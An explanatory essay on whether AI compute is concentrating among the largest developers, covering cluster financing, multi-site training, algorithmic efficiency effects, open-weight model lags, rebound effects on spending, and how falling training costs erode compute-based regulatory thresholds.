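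Governments have tried to widen access with public machines. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024 to give researchers computing time, and Britain's Isambard-AI opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each chip is about as powerful as an H100, Isambard-AI has around 0.5% of Colossus 2's computing power. These programmes can greatly help a researcher who would otherwise have eight chips, but they don't give the public sector a frontier machine. A large government could afford the $38 billion for one, so public systems are small partly by choice.

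New companies' ability to borrow is a stronger objection. Anthropic had annual revenue of less than $9 billion when it announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, and lenders have since committed nearly the full amount. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

The terms of the loans make this less encouraging for newcomers. Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the buildings. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it didn't. The gap overstates the value of Broadcom's backing, because the lenders without it are also last in line for repayment. Still, a newcomer seems to be able to borrow on this scale most easily when an established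 company expects to profit from the newcomer's success.

Having a large machine doesn't guarantee a place among the leaders. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), xAI built Colossus 1 in record time, but by mid-2026 it was handing the site to Anthropic because xAI couldn't use it. The Chinese company DeepSeek may be the next to try. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The reports rely on unnamed sources, however, and the project would need a very large number of Huawei chips, which are scarce.

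### Training across several sites

Developers can also split a training run across sites, so that no single site has to supply all the power. Google and OpenAI reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. The five sites behind Anthropic's building loans range from 168 to 430 megawatts, and sites of that size are much easier to connect to a grid than a single 1.4-gigawatt site. But splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips or the total energy it needs, so it mainly helps companies that can already pay for both. If splitting becomes common, a company's total capacity will be a better measure of its position than the size of its largest site.

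In principle, smaller institutions could use the same technique to pool their machines. If 100 universities each contributed $10 million, they could pay for about 118 megawatts for a year at Epoch AI's cost figure, or a ninth of New Carlisle's power. That might be enough for one large training run, since Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required. But the universities would have little left for the experiments that precede such a run, and all 100 would have to agree on which model to train.

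## Whether more efficient algorithms spread AI or favour the largest developers

The universities could also wait, because the cost of training a given model falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites the example of image recognition, where training a network to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. But the largest developers benefit from the same cheaper chips and better methods, so by the time the universities can afford to train today's best model, someone else will have trained a better one.

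### The access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model each year, which helps the richest developers too. A single improvement has both effects, but the performance effect fades as performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so newer methods can make them cheaper but hardly any better.

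Suppose a large developer trains with 100 times as much compute as a small one, both use the same methods, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If the small developer's compute stays the same, it will match today's large model in:

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

If the small developer keeps the same budget and operations per dollar grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, the wait falls to about 3.2 years. After 4.2 years, though, the large developer's methods will have improved 100-fold as well. If the small developer's compute hasn't grown by then, the large developer will still be 100 times ahead in effective compute if its own compute hasn't changed, and about 85,000 times ahead if its compute has grown fivefold a year, like that of the largest training runs.

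### The argument from diminishing returns

Even a lead of that size in effective compute may not mean a large lead in ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by 2.8. A scaling law gives each model's loss:

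loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. Applying the formula to both developers gives:

| Years after an equal start | Ratio of spending | Loss above the floor, fixed budget | Loss above the floor, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
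| 15 | 200 million | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the difference in spending keeps growing. By then the big spender has removed most of the loss that compute can remove, while the meek developer still has plenty left. Under OpenAI's older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

Whether a small gap in loss matters depends on what people want from a model. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, elementary arithmetic makes up very little of the text a model is trained on, but predicting it requires learning the rules. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data, because those models are no longer learning to predict a fixed body of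 human text.

In a follow-up from the same research group, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) make the argument more precise. They prove that the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score out of 100. On well-behaved measures without a maximum, the gap shrinks to zero only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This is the threshold because taking the logarithm of the two developers' exponential growth gives straight lines with different slopes, and taking it again leaves a constant gap between them.

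Two models can therefore converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose the small developer's model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the large developer's on 0.1%. Their per-step accuracy is nearly the same, at 99% and 99.9%. But if any wrong step makes a job fail, the small developer's model has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job, while the large developer's has an even chance of finishing a 693-step job. If both developers then cut their error rates tenfold, the gap in accuracy shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, but the job lengths grow to 693 and 6,931 steps, about ten times as far apart as before.

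A programmer who checks the work every few steps would have less and less reason to pay for the larger model, while one who wants to hand over a month-long project would have more. The first of these shifts has already happened in chess, where a cheap smartphone can now beat any human player, even though larger computers still play better.

The evidence on whether meek models are catching up is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly closed in on the best MMLU-Pro scores, but that test has a ceiling, so some convergence was inevitable. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. The evidence for catching up is therefore stronger for people who run models than for people who train them. Gundlach and colleagues reason that a tenfold fall in running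 costs lets a user run a model ten times as large, which corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute because a larger model also trains on more text.

### How far open models lag

People who only want to run a model can download one with open weights. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months and 7 points.

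The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, still found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

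These short lags don't show that developers with tiny budgets can keep up. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about 58,000 times the compute that $1,000 buys at the start of the meek-model calculation, though roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier and scored slightly higher. The open models come from well-funded companies, but their rivals have far more money. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

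Published lags are also backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. In the earlier example, the small developer is 4.2 years behind by the second measure. By the first, it is only 1.7 years behind if the large developer's effective compute has been growing 15-fold a year (threefold from algorithms and fivefold from compute). A follower with a four-month lag will therefore reach the leader's present position in four months only if it can improve as fast as the leader has.

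For everyone else, open weights make the access effect much stronger, because somebody else has already paid for the training. Epoch AI's list includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Many customers don't need a frontier model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief as saying that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. This wider access depends on companies continuing to release the weights of models that are very expensive to train.

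### Methods that help large developers more

The example of the two developers assumed that better methods help both equally, but the experiments comparing LSTMs with Transformers suggest otherwise. In the results that Epoch AI describes, switching to the Transformer was worth a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Suppose two developers have those amounts of compute. Before the switch, one has 30 times as much as the other. Afterward, measured by the compute an LSTM would need, its lead is:

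30 × 26 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 124

Both developers gain from the switch, but the larger one gains about four times as much, if results from such tiny models hold for commercial ones. Fogelson and colleagues add that on a measure with a maximum, such gains would delay small developers in catching up but wouldn't stop them.

Secrecy can have a similar effect. Mertens and colleagues attribute between 14% and 34% of the differences in models' scores to lasting differences between developers, depending on which models they include. If the small developer in the example received only half of each year's progress on a logarithmic scale, its efficiency would grow by a factor of about 1.73 a year (the square root of 3), and it would need 8.4 years instead of 4.2.

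However, secrets seem to spread fairly quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leading developer pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. If so, the measured lag will depend partly on the point in the cycle at which it is taken.

Small developers also have good methods, at least for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score about 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold. Some of those small models probably learned from the outputs of larger ones or were trained for that kind of test, so the figure doesn't show that their makers could match a frontier model with so little compute.

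### When lower costs raise spending

One might expect better algorithms to narrow the gap in another way, by letting large developers buy fewer chips. Whether they would depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. Suppose a company buys 10 million AI answers a year at 10 cents each, and a new algorithm halves both the compute per answer and the price:

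| Elasticity | Answers bought | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 10 million | $1 million |
| 0.5 | 14 million | $0.71 million |
| 1 | 20 million | $1 million |
| 1.5 | 28 million | $1.41 million |

Compute use changes in proportion to spending. With an elasticity of 1.5, an algorithm that needs half as much compute for each answer leads the company to use 41% more compute in total. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. Here it is large enough to raise total use, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

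After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, some commentators predicted lower demand for chips. An essay from Epoch AI argues the opposite. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly, so better algorithms don't always reduce spending. But the increase doesn't show that better algorithms raised spending, because developers had also learned that larger models work better. The essay gives no measured elasticity for AI.

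Greater efficiency has affected consumption differently in other markets. More efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars mostly hasn't increased fuel use. US spending on computing hardware grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. Its share then fell to about 0.6% even though computing kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people already had the devices they wanted. Spending on AI could follow the same pattern if AI stays roughly as useful as today's chatbots. The essay's author expects AI to become able to do most jobs, in which case companies might spend on compute what they now spend on wages, about 60% of US GDP.

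A rebound doesn't automatically favour large developers, since the extra spending could come from thousands of small ones. It does favour them when a new method still works at the largest scale, because each dollar they add to a huge training run then buys more than before. The essay counts DeepSeek-V3's main innovations among such methods and contrasts them with distillation, which mostly widens access to abilities that a larger model already has.

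### What rising efficiency does to legal thresholds

Some rules for advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in the United States as of 2025. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today will take about 4 × 10²² in five years. To keep covering models with that ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold 243-fold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold could cover more models each year while also missing more of those with the ability that originally worried lawmakers.

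In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a stricter system, in which governments ban training above a threshold and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. He warns that algorithmic progress, which he puts at 3× to 60× a year, would force governments to keep lowering the threshold. It could also make dangerous models trainable on clusters too small to monitor, and eventually on a single consumer graphics card. He therefore thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research. The 60× comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, whose more robust median estimate was 16×.

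How soon a single card would be enough depends heavily on the rate. A card that does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second does about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the compute required would shrink to one year's work for that card in:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until one card is enough |
|---|---|
| 60× | 2.5 years |
| 16× | 3.7 years |
| 3× | 9.4 years |
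| 1.57× | 23 years |

Researchers measured the last rate in small models with newer data and training recipes. If gains depend on scale, it may be closer to what the smallest developers experience than the faster rates, which come largely from companies with large budgets. These times don't account for faster cards or the difficulty of fitting a large model into one card's memory, so they aren't forecasts. But they show that a threshold could stay useful against the smallest developers for much longer than headline rates imply.

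Large developers would probably still reach a new dangerous ability first, because of the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these developers can address the most severe risks for a time, and that governments should use the delay before others catch up to prepare defences. Fogelson and colleagues similarly argue that export controls on chips only delay a rival in gaining an ability that is useful once it passes a fixed level, but can preserve a lasting lead where being further ahead always helps.

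For abilities that appear in open models, the delay may be much shorter than the table suggests. Epoch AI's list includes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. The attacker doesn't have to train anything, so a limit on training compute has no effect once the weights are public. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may need only a few to run, so controlling its use would mean monitoring even small clusters.
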